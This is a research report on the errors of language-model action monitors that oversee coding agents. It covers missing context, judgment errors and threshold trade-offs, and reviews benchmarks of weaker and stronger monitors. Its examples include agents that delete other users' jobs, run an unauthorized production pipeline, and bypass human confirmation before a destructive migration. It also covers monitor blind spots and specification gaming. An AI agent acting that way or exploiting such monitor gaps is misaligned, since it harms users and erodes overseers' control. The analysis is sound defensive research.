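# Where the errors of language-model action monitors remain as the monitors get stronger

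## What an action monitor is and how its mistakes are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, edit files and send network requests, reads the results, and picks its next step. An action monitor is a language model that reads an agent's actions, along with some of the surrounding record, and judges whether they are safe or authorized. Companies that sell coding agents use monitors in place of a person who would otherwise approve every command. Researchers also study monitors as a guard against agents with hidden goals. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on weaker monitors that oversee stronger agents, assumes that the monitor is trustworthy and that the agent may not be.

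Some of a monitor's mistakes should disappear as the model behind it improves, but others may remain, for instance when the monitor never received a fact it needed to judge the action correctly.

A user who shares a computing cluster with colleagues tells an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queries the cluster, picks the job whose name matches best, and tries to delete it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on the monitor inside the company's coding agent, includes this case among several adapted from the company's internal incident log. Deleting the job is routine if it belongs to the user and is the one they meant, but a delete command that can look the same can destroy days of work if the job belongs to a colleague.

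### From proposed action to verdict

Fixed rules decide which actions go to the monitor. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code runs read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory without review. It usually does the same for actions that match the user's own "allow" rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, an environment with limits on files and network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the monitor reviews only requests to step outside those limits. Deleting a job on a shared cluster would normally reach the monitor in either product, but it might not if the user had earlier written a rule that allows the cluster's delete command.

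The monitor then receives some part of the trajectory, which is the record of one agent run: user messages, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the agent's own text. *Back to Basics* writes the trajectory as a sequence of actions and outputs, $\mathcal{T} = ((a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_n,o_n))$, and gives the monitor the user's task $x$ and a view $\mathcal{T}'$ of that sequence, which may omit parts of it. Systems differ a good deal in what they omit. In Claude Code, the view contains the user's messages, most tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes tool results because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions, and removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to give a bad verdict. OpenAI gives its monitor a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs. That monitor can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely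 does.

On the cluster, a monitor with Claude Code's view receives the request "cancel my job", the agent's query, and a command to delete, say, job abc123. It does not receive the list of jobs and owners that the query returned. Anthropic acknowledges, using the same identifier, that if the user never named the job, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. A monitor with Codex's view might have the list, if it was not cut when the transcript was shortened.

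Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much text a model may generate to think before it gives its verdict. Claude Code's monitor starts with a single yes-or-no token and reasons at length only about actions that this quick pass flags. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs its monitor at a low reasoning setting. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tests 16 models as monitors, with their built-in thinking off and at a high setting. The monitors had to write out a structured rationale in both conditions, so even the "off" runs included some written reasoning.

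A monitor returns either a verdict (allow or block) or a number. Apollo Research asks for a severity score from 1 to 10, where 10 means catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organization. *Back to Basics* uses a suspicion score, which rises with the probability that a human ought to look at the run. These scores measure different things. If an agent kills a job that probably belongs to the user, but the loss would be disastrous if it belongs to someone else, a monitor could reasonably give the action a low suspicion score and a high severity score.

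A blocking monitor decides whether to allow an action before it runs. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent is told when an action is blocked, then looks for a safer route or asks the user. Other monitors read whole trajectories afterwards, often in batches, to find the runs a person should review. Apollo Research assumes this setting. A later review can use everything the run produced, including the consequences of deleting a colleague's job, but it comes too late to prevent the deletion.

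### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a harmful or unauthorized action that the monitor lets through, and the miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of such actions that it lets through. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. If the monitor returns a number, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which it starts flagging actions. The table uses invented counts for a monitor that scored 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions from 1 to 4.

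| Score | Harmful actions with this score | Harmless actions with this score | Misses if flagging starts here | False alarms if flagging starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 50 (50%) | 10 (1%) |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 20 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| 2 | 15 | 150 | 5 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| 1 | 5 | 800 | 0 (0%) | 1,000 (100%) |

With the threshold at 3, the monitor misses 20 harmful actions and flags 50 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the misses to 5 but raises false alarms to 200. Raising it to 4 cuts false alarms to 10, but the monitor then misses half the harmful actions. Changing the threshold doesn't change any action's score, so the monitor is no better or worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A drop in miss rate from 20% to 5% is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

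AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, counting a tie as half, so it doesn't depend on the operator's threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, each harmful action with a score of 4 ranks above 990 of the harmless ones and ties with 10. Doing the same calculation for the other rows and averaging over all the harmful actions gives an AUC of 0.94. To raise it, the monitor would have to score harmful actions higher or harmless ones lower. In practice, the best monitor in *SHADE Arena*, a 2025 benchmark of sabotage by agents, reached 0.87, though that figure is dated.

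AUC also takes in thresholds that nobody would use. If the monitor in the table learned to give some harmless actions a 1 where it used to give a 2, its AUC would rise and it would catch nothing more at a threshold of 3. *Back to Basics* deals with this by fixing the false-alarm rate first. It picks a tolerable rate $\alpha$, sets the threshold $q_\alpha$ so that harmless runs exceed it no more often than that, and looks for the monitor with the highest

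$$\Pr[M(x,\mathcal{T}') > q_\alpha \mid y = 1],$$

where $M$ is the monitor's score and $y = 1$ marks a harmful run. Apollo Research makes a related distinction between putting cases in the right order, which is enough for finding the worst 50 runs, and putting them at the right level, which matters when every score above 8 triggers a review. A monitor could rank cluster deletions perfectly and still score them all two points too low. Those misses look like failures of understanding in a results table, and a lower threshold would remove them.

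Anthropic reports a real example of this trade-off in Claude Code. A quick first pass, instructed to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real overeager actions, which are meant to help the user but go beyond what the user authorized. A slower pass then uses reasoning to recheck whatever the first pass flagged, and the final rates are 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses. The slower pass can only clear flagged actions, so it cannot reduce misses. Neither pair of rates is better on both measures, and two points are too few to show how much of the change came from the reasoning and how much from a more lenient standard.

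Rates also depend on what counts as one case. In one of the tests that Trębacz and colleagues report, a run counts as caught if the monitor would reject any of its actions, which is easier than catching the particular action that does the harm. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless actions. With 10 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones, the monitor in the table, at a threshold of 3, would catch 8 of the harmful actions and raise 500 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that repeated false warnings reduce people's trust and make them less willing to respond to the next one.

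### Facts outside the command

A monitor can separate harmful from harmless actions only if its input differs between them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a user asks an agent to remove build artifacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate. In the other, the project's build file makes the command also delete the source code and the repository's history. A monitor that reads only the request and the command gets the same input in both cases, so the lowest error rate it can reach depends on how often each workspace occurs.

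Wu and colleagues propose running each command in a container that the system can restore, recording the effects, and giving the monitor a short report of them before anything becomes permanent. This helps with the build file but would not help with the cluster job. The system cannot roll back effects outside the container, so it cuts the container's network access. The report would show that the command had tried to contact the cluster, but not whose job it was targeting.

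In the cluster case, whether the deletion is acceptable depends on who owns the job and whether the deletion was permitted. A single query to the cluster's records shows who owns the job. Permission is harder to establish. The user may have typed it into the session, or a colleague may have given it in person, which no log would record. Permission can also override ownership, since deleting a colleague's job is fine if the colleague agreed.

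Anthropic's rules approximate these facts with things a transcript can show. The documented default rules let the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but they block cluster commands that reach past the resource the user named, such as an `--all` flag that catches other users' jobs. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* counts the user as having given permission only if they described the exact action, so "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history. By that standard, "delete job abc123" would authorize the deletion but "cancel my job" probably would not, and blocking the deletion would be a false alarm if the job turned out to be the user's.

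### What can lie behind a recorded error

When a test records that a monitor got a case wrong, the cause may be any of these:

- A missing-context error is one that no reader could reliably avoid from the input the monitor had, as when the record names the job and not its owner.
- A judgment error is one on a case that the monitor's input was enough to decide correctly, as when the record names a colleague as the owner and the monitor allows the deletion anyway.
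- A coverage gap is a harmful action that never went to the monitor, as when a user's rule lets every delete command through.
- A label error is a case that counts as a monitor error because the reference answer is wrong or disputable, as when the colleague had agreed to the deletion and the person who labeled the case did not know.

Some errors are hard to classify. Codex's monitor can look things up, so if it could have checked the owner and didn't, the error could be counted as a missing fact or as a misjudgment about what to check. The second seems closer to the truth. Missing context can also cause false alarms. For example, Anthropic has a rule that blocks a recursive forced delete when its target is a variable whose value came only from earlier command output, which the monitor never receives. Counting only misses will therefore undercount the errors caused by missing context.

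No known study sorts every miss by cause across a range of model sizes, so this report has to use several kinds of partial evidence to judge which of the four remains if stronger models still err as monitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists ambiguous user intent and too little context about the user's environment as reasons a risky action may get through, but gives no proportions.

The kind of error that dominates affects what an operator should pay for. If most are judgment errors, a larger monitor may be worth its higher price. Apollo Research measured about $0.04 per trajectory for Gemini 3 Flash, its cheap recommendation, and $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best single model at ranking cases, both at high reasoning. If the monitor isn't told who owns the job, a more expensive model will lack the same information, and the money is better spent on giving it the owner's name.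 Coverage gaps require different rules about what goes to review, and label errors require a better test.

Some facts are known only to the user, so someone has to ask, but asking works less well than one might hope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment, a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's figures favor its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so people do read some questions before they answer. A question such as "Is abc123 your job?" may get a more careful reply than another request to approve a command.

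## Theory: which mistakes a larger monitor could remove

Suppose 100 users send an agent the same request, "cancel my job", and the agent proposes one deletion for each user. In 30 cases, the job belongs to a colleague who has not agreed to the deletion. The monitor receives the request and the command but not the owner's name, and the job numbers don't indicate who owns the jobs.

If the monitor allows all 100 deletions, it makes 30 errors, all of them misses. If it blocks 20 at random, it stops on average 6 harmful deletions and 14 harmless ones, leaving 24 misses and 14 false alarms, or 38 errors. A better model could avoid 8 of these errors by allowing every deletion. It could not avoid the other 30, because each request is more likely to be harmless than harmful and nothing in the input separates them. A query that returned each job's owner would let the monitor avoid those 30.

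### The floor and the excess

The same split applies to any mixture of cases. Call the monitor's input $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the action is unsafe given that input. Allowing the action is wrong with probability $p(x)$, and blocking it is wrong with probability $1-p(x)$. No reader can do better than pick the smaller risk every time, so the lowest achievable error rate is

$$\mathrm{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}\big].$$

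Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use it to ask how much room a classifier has left to improve. A monitor's actual error rate is this floor plus an excess:

$$\mathrm{Err}(M) = \mathrm{Err}^* + \mathbb{E}\big[\,|1-2p(x)|\;w(x)\,\big],$$

where $w(x)$ is how often the monitor gives the riskier of the two verdicts on input $x$. In the example, $p(x)$ is 0.3 for every request, so the floor is 0.3. Blocking is the riskier verdict and the monitor gives it 20% of the time, so the excess is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 errors per 100.

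A larger model with the same input can reduce the excess but not the floor. Broadly, the floor consists of missing-context errors and the excess of judgment errors, but the excess is a difference between totals, not a set of specific errors. The random blocker's excess of 8, for example, is the 14 false alarms it raises that the best rule would avoid, minus the 6 misses it avoids that the best rule would make.

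An operator can sometimes cut the excess without a larger model. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to randomness in sampling a model's output from uncertainty due to ambiguous inputs or gaps in the model's knowledge. If the 20 random blocks come from sampling, an operator could run the same monitor five times on each request and take the majority verdict, which would leave about 6 random blocks and an excess of about 2.

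### What extra information does

On average, an extra fact can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged, since the monitor can always ignore it. Individual cases can still become harder to judge. Suppose the monitor also sees the agent's query to the cluster, and that 50 of the 100 queries filtered the job list by the user's name. A colleague owns the job in 2 of those 50 cases (perhaps because the users share an account) and in 28 of the other 50. The best rule now allows the filtered cases and blocks the rest, which gives 2 misses and 22 false alarms. The floor has fallen from 30 errors to 24, but the chance of harm in an unfiltered case has risen from 30% to 56%, which is close to even. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a similar example from property sales, in which a listing that seemed almost certain not to sell becomes about as likely to sell as not once the model is told that it is a Park Avenue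 penthouse.

When context is missing, the relative severity of misses and false alarms determines which error the best monitor makes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, allowing all 100 of the original requests gives a loss of 300 units and blocking them all gives a loss of 70. Blocking has the lower expected loss whenever $10\,p(x) > 1-p(x)$, that is, when the chance of harm is above about 9%. The best monitor would therefore block everything and raise 70 false alarms. Ranking monitors by their number of errors can give the wrong order here. The random blocker makes more errors than the monitor that allows everything, but its loss is lower, at 254 units.

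A larger monitor may also fail to remove some of the excess. Suppose that at one company every job whose name starts with `n-` belongs to the night team, and that no public document mentions this. A colleague could tell from the name alone whose job it is, but a model that has no information about the convention can't, whatever its size. Young (2026) proves a general result of this sort in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from a region where the label is a coin flip. Adding more of them never reduces the uncertainty about a question outside that region, but a single observation from the right place removes it. For the night team, that observation is one sentence in the monitor's instructions. The formula counts such errors as excess, but treating them as missing context is more useful because supplying a fact fixes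 them.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came close to measuring the split, though for question answering and with models that are now old. It used a model to label whether the retrieved text for each question held enough to answer it, and these labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. Larger models did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. Smaller models often failed even with sufficient text. This is roughly the pattern to expect if scale cuts the excess and leaves the floor. The sorting was imperfect, because leading models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly without sufficient text, partly from memory and partly by luck. Similarly, a monitor that allows every deletion gets 70 right without knowing any of the owners.

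### Five tests of a single error

Outside an invented example nobody knows $p(x)$, so a researcher who wants to explain a recorded error has to rely on indirect signs. There are five obvious ones:

- Does another reader of the same input get the case right?
- Does adding a fact change the verdict?
- Does removing irrelevant text change it?
- Does the monitor's rationale name the danger?
- Is its confidence low?

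If another monitor catches a harmful deletion from the same input, this suggests that the input was enough only if that monitor also allows matching harmless cases. A monitor that blocks every deletion would catch all 30 harmful ones without distinguishing them from harmless ones.

It is just as hard to draw a conclusion when every monitor fails, because strong monitors that share an error may lack the same fact or share a bias from training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that language models acting as judges share errors far more often than chance would predict, but could not identify why. When only two verdicts are possible, all monitors that err on a case agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) derives the chance that a whole panel settles on one wrong answer. For four monitors that are each wrong 10% of the time and choose between two verdicts, the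 formula gives 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent and about 3 in 100 if the correlation between any two is 0.5. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that any check based on disagreement will struggle to find such shared errors.

Suppose the monitor allows a harmful deletion, then blocks it once the input includes the line "owner: Dana". The monitor may have lacked the owner's name, or the name may already have been in the log, 400 lines earlier, and the new line only drew attention to it. The monitor may also treat any remark about ownership as a warning. Changing the added line to name the user as the owner would test this last explanation, because a monitor that reacts to any such remark will still block the deletion, while one that uses the name will allow it.

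A model can change its verdict when only the wording of its input changes. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) reworded a legal question without altering its meaning, and the five models they tested changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of their verdicts. An experiment that adds facts to a monitor's input therefore needs a comparison in which only the wording changes. If adding a fact doesn't change the verdict, the monitor may be unable to use the fact, or the fact may not have been decisive.

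Cutting text from the monitor's input is a more reliable test, because it can't add information and so can't lower the floor. If a monitor makes fewer errors over many cases after someone trims its input, the reduction must be in the excess errors. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) examined questions that models answered correctly without any passages but got wrong when given irrelevant ones. With random passages, 60% of the errors on one set of multi-step questions arose in the intermediate steps. The test is much weaker for a single case, since a shorter input may just make the monitor more suspicious, or a second run may come out differently by chance. The researcher also has to know which text is irrelevant, and may cut the deciding fact by mistake.

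A rationale such as "this job may belong to another user" suggests that the monitor recognized the danger and allowed the action anyway. But a monitor could write that sentence about every deletion without it affecting the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether stated reasons affect verdicts in legal cases. They required seven models to name the legal authority behind a verdict, then swapped the authority for an unrelated one while keeping the facts the same. The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but on two sets of court cases only 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts changed with the swap. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be sound, because two authorities can legitimately lead to the same outcome.

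A danger that the monitor leaves out of its rationale may still have influenced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models relied on a hint but didn't mention it in their explanations. A monitor's claim that information was missing also needs checking. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures, has a separate category for agents that claim a fact is missing when it is in their context.

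The remaining way to tell these mistakes apart is by the monitor's confidence. A monitor that understood the deletion requests would put the chance of harm at 30% each time, so middling confidence should indicate missing context, and a confident error should indicate poor judgment. This works only if the confidence reflects the individual case, which calibration (a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) does not guarantee. Ushio and colleagues note that a classifier that always gives the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated. A monitor that answered 30% for every deletion would pass a calibration test, but it would still answer 30% when the log named the owner.

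ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, offer some encouragement. They asked 15 models 200 four-option questions, 50 of which the models had no way of knowing the answer to. On those 50, the better models tended to report about 25% confidence, as someone who was guessing should. Across all the questions, though, five of the 15 scored worse than random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would have done. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence varied too little with the difficulty of the task, though it tracked correctness better in reasoning models.

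A model's confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that certain phrases in a model's own reasoning raised its confidence. Having more text to read may also raise it. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no retrieved text but only 18.6% of them when it had some, even though the text was often insufficient. A monitor reading a long log that never mentions the owner could become overconfident in the same way.

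*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement between different models can expose some confident errors. But disagreement is a poor measure of how much is unknown. Young shows that disagreement among separately trained networks can fall to zero while the uncertainty does not change.

### Why a plateau does not show missing context

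Suppose that monitors of four increasing sizes make 38, 33, 31 and 31 errors on the 100 deletion requests. In this example the last two have nearly reached the floor, but the error counts alone don't show this. The counts would be the same if all the larger models had learned to treat the word "my" as proof of ownership and ignore a log that named someone else, or if the remaining errors were label errors or coverage gaps. A sample of 100 cases is also too small to establish that the curve is flat. The standard error at this rate is almost 5 points, so a real improvement from 31 to 27 errors could easily go unnoticed.

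Sadhu and colleagues found a plateau of this kind in the legal experiments. Larger models did not close the gap between naming an authority and depending on it, although the facts of the case were in the prompt. In one comparison, the share of verdicts that changed with the authority was 33.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 31.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family. With 30 cases per model, that is no difference. Most of the models were small by current standards, so a frontier model might behave differently.

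An error curve that is still falling doesn't rule out missing context either. In the example, the floor was 30 even while the errors fell from 38 to 33.

The error rate of the best available monitor is only an upper bound on the floor. To show that the floor is above zero, a researcher needs cases with the same input but different correct verdicts, such as the deletion requests or the two workspaces in which `make clean` does different things.

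*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) also gives a direct method for estimating a floor from labels. For a monitor, several people would judge each case from the monitor's input alone, and the share who called it unsafe would be the estimate of $p(x)$. The estimated floor is too low when few people judge each case. If three reviewers each call a deletion unsafe with probability 0.3, independently, they are unanimous 37% of the time, and the estimated floor is about 21 errors per 100 such deletions instead of 30. The estimate can also be too high, because people may disagree about things that a better reader could settle. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of small photographs for which the floor estimated from human labels was higher than an existing image classifier's error rate, which is impossible for a true floor.

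### Monitors that can look things up

So far the monitor's input has been fixed. A monitor that can run its own queries partly chooses its input, so its floor depends on which queries it can run. Young makes the general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what information someone can acquire. Read access to the cluster's records lowers the floor for the 100 deletion requests from 30 errors to zero. But if colleagues had agreed in person to 4 of the 30 deletions, a monitor that looked up the owners and blocked all 30 would raise 4 false alarms that no query could have prevented.

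If the monitor could have looked up an owner's name, that name no longer counts as missing context. This leaves more mistakes that a larger monitor could remove, because a stronger model may choose its queries better. Evidence from agents gives some reason for doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, describes an agent that acted on a visibly incomplete instruction. In another case, an agent delayed a harmless action by asking for a customer's account number that the task did not require.

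A monitor can be right to skip a query. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, looking up the owner prevents an average of 0.3 errors per deletion request, while a query about a routine action with a 1% chance of harm prevents at most 0.01. Checking everything would also make the monitor slow and expensive. To classify an error by a monitor that can run queries, a researcher has to know which queries were available and whether, given the information the monitor had at the time, one of them was worth the delay and expense.

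## Benchmark comparisons of weaker and stronger monitors

When several models judge the same record and one does better, a fact missing from the record cannot explain the difference. Comparing models on the same cases therefore helps identify some of the errors that a stronger monitor removes, but it is less informative about the errors that the best model still makes.

Apollo Research ran such a comparison in July 2026, with 16 models and 2,904 coding trajectories. It began with real coding sessions, some of its own and some from a public collection called SWE-chat. A language model edited one failure into each session, aiming for a chosen severity, and a filter dropped the sessions that no longer looked plausible. The failures were of five types:

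- exposed credentials, as when the agent writes a password into a source file or a log
- exposed personal data
- deletions that the user did not authorize
- instruction-following violations, such as ignoring a limit the user set or a correction the user made halfway through
- safety and security issues, a broad type that runs from exploitable code to actions outside the agent's authority

Each monitor read a whole trajectory and a scoring guide for one type of failure, then gave a severity score from 1 to 10. It was not told what the editing model had inserted, where, or at what severity. Checking for one known type is probably easier than monitoring in daily use, where a monitor has to check for every type at once.

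The reference severities came from a longer pipeline of several models that had the details of each edit. The researchers adjusted this pipeline until it matched their judgment in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. A good result therefore means agreement with other language models, which is a weakness of the design.

The study uses two measures. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if a monitor puts the trajectories in the same order of severity as the reference, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Mean absolute error is the average gap, in points, between the monitor's score and the reference score.

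### Newer and larger models score better on average

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 5 came close at 40% of the cost. Small models did much worse. With built-in thinking off, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both reached 0.89, while GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.72, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.67. Turning thinking on narrowed this gap but did not close it.

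All the monitors read the same trajectories, so most of the gap between small and large models must come from the small models' errors in judgment. Some of it also comes from inconsistency. When Apollo Research had models score the same trajectories several times, the smaller models' scores varied more between runs. Averaging repeated scores helped some small models but did little for the largest ones, which suggests that the large models' remaining errors mostly recur from run to run.

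Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently scored moderate and severe violations too low, and its mean absolute error was about as high as the small models'. Apollo recommends the older Gemini 3 Flash as the cheap option instead. It also advises against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 because other tested models performed better or cost less.

Performance also varied by type of failure. Nearly every monitor did best on deletions, by both rank correlation and mean absolute error, and most did worst on instruction-following violations. A single monitor's rank correlation could differ by about 0.15 between types, and its mean absolute error by about 0.9 points, though Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did well on all five types.

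This may be because a deletion leaves a recognizable command in the trajectory, though Apollo did not test that explanation. To catch an instruction-following violation, the monitor has to find an action and connect it to something the user wrote or implied, perhaps much earlier. Part of the difference could also be an artifact, because cases that range from trivial to disastrous are easier to rank than cases of middling severity. That seems less likely to be the main explanation, because a wider range would not by itself reduce the mean absolute error, which was also lower for deletions.

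The good results on deletions do not carry over to the cluster job, because Apollo's monitors could see the full session and the editing model had inserted failures meant to be recognizable from that session.

### Seeing a violation and discounting it

Apollo Research also describes how individual models went wrong, though it does not count how often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite assessed how well the agent had done its task instead of applying the severity scale, and Gemini 3.5 Flash often did the same. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations. GPT-5.4 Mini flagged them but then discounted them heavily because of the surrounding session.

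Claude models often made that last mistake too, particularly when the work was local or internal, or when the action was only planned. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another strong model, tended to let an action pass if it looked like part of authorized work or if nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In one case, it let an agent bypass a request for human confirmation before a destructive database migration. Small models more often failed to flag violations and strong ones more often discounted them, but the two groups' errors overlapped.

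Models of different strength also overestimated severity. GPT-5.4 Nano attributed worst-case harm to routine actions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score violations as production incidents regardless of context.

Apollo describes two cases in detail. In one, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests. The agent also ran the full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to production data and ran up API charges. In the other, an agent committed a website token to a configuration file, correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

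| | Unauthorized production run | Public website token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference severity | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

All seven monitors scored the production run below the reference, although Apollo considers a score of 7 defensible. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have made a judgment error. It identified the violation but called it "minor excessive agency" because the bug fix was correct, the pipeline finished without errors and the system was internal. None of these facts means that the user had authorized the run. The error-free finish was also partly luck, and a monitor deciding before the run could not have relied on it.

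The score of 5 from Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 is harder to classify. Both called the run a material failure but scored it more leniently because they considered the damage recoverable. They misjudged this if the session showed how hard the changes would be to undo. But if that depended on backups the session never mentioned, they lacked the relevant fact and assumed the damage could be undone. Missing context can therefore lead a monitor to score a violation leniently even when it has recognized it.

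The table also shows that a monitor can miss a harmful action because the cutoff is too high or because it doesn't score that action above a harmless one. If monitors flag scores of 7 or higher, a cutoff Apollo uses as an illustration, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flag the production run but not the token, GPT-5.5 flags both, and the other four flag neither. Lowering the cutoff to 5 would let Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro catch the production run without a false alarm on the token. No cutoff would separate the two cases for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each gave both cases the same score.

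Two cases are far too few to rank models. Gemini 2.5 Pro does best on these two, but Apollo advises against using it as the only monitor, and GPT-5.5 is among the best in the full test.

In *SHADE Arena*, the 2025 sabotage benchmark, monitors also sometimes noticed harm but scored it low, and sometimes accepted a clearly false justification.

A monitor that correctly flags a run may not have found what was wrong with it. *HINTBench* (2026) tests models on runs that go wrong without any attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 at detecting the risky runs, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. When it also had to identify the risky step and classify the risk, its score fell to 45.9 with broad categories and 36.1 with twelve narrower ones. Some of that drop comes from the difficulty of the labels, but a monitor that flags a run because of the wrong step may have been right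 by luck.

### Errors that models in one family share

Apollo Research tested whether models err on the same trajectories. It subtracted each monitor's score from the reference and correlated these residuals for each pair of models. The highest correlation within the Claude family was 0.78, and the correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.76. At 0.78, one model's residuals account for about 61% of the variation in the other's. The Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern.

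The extra agreement within the Claude and GPT families points to shared bias. Every model read the same trajectories, and Apollo compared them all with the same reference scores, so a missing fact or a wrong reference score should push the residuals of all the models, including the Gemini models, in the same direction. The extra agreement therefore needs a cause specific to the Claude and GPT families, such as similar training data or a company's view of what counts as serious.

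The correlation isn't proof, for two reasons. Models in a family may use the scale in the same way without misreading the same cases. If two models both avoid high scores, they will score severe trajectories far below the reference and mild ones close to it, which is enough to make their residuals correlate. Models in a family may also respond to a missing fact in the same way. If a session doesn't show whether deleted data can be restored, Claude models might tend to assume that it can, while GPT models assume the worst. That bias would be real, but adding a sentence about backups to the session would remove the errors.

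Monitors from different model families also seem to share some errors. Averaging several models' scores reduces their independent errors but not their shared ones. If three equally accurate monitors made independent errors and had no common bias, averaging their scores would cut the typical error by about 42%. In Apollo's test, GPT-5.5 was the best single model on this measure, with a typical error of 0.90 points, which a 42% cut would reduce to about 0.52. The best trio, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 0.82, and even that is optimistic because Apollo chose the trio after seeing the results. The three models are not equally accurate, which explains part of the shortfall, but much of the remaining error is probably common to all three companies' models or lies in the reference scores.

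Research on other tasks has found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models more often agree on wrong answers when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The questions may explain part of this agreement, since some wrong answers are close enough to the right one to mislead any good model. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which means that the ten provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among accurate frontier models, even those from different providers.

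*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of automated judge that score work against written criteria. Their errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, biases from training, reluctance to give top marks, disagreement among the human raters, and unwritten conventions that the raters followed. Its data can't show which of these caused the errors. If the cause is an unwritten convention, like the night team's job names, the model lacks context, and an extra line of instructions may be enough to fix even an error that every strong model makes.

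### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Apollo's severity scores leave the choice of threshold open. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, asked 22 models for yes-or-no verdicts, which give miss and false-alarm rates directly. Their 3,010 cases come in pairs, one harmful and one harmless response to the same kind of task. Most are answers, solutions or pieces of code, so the results apply only indirectly to monitors of agent actions. The cases fall into three categories:

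- Safety and permission violations include complying with a harmful request and writing insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias covers responses in which a misleading hint steered a model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how someone will evaluate the work. The researchers planted the incentive, and two reviewers had to agree that a response took advantage of it.

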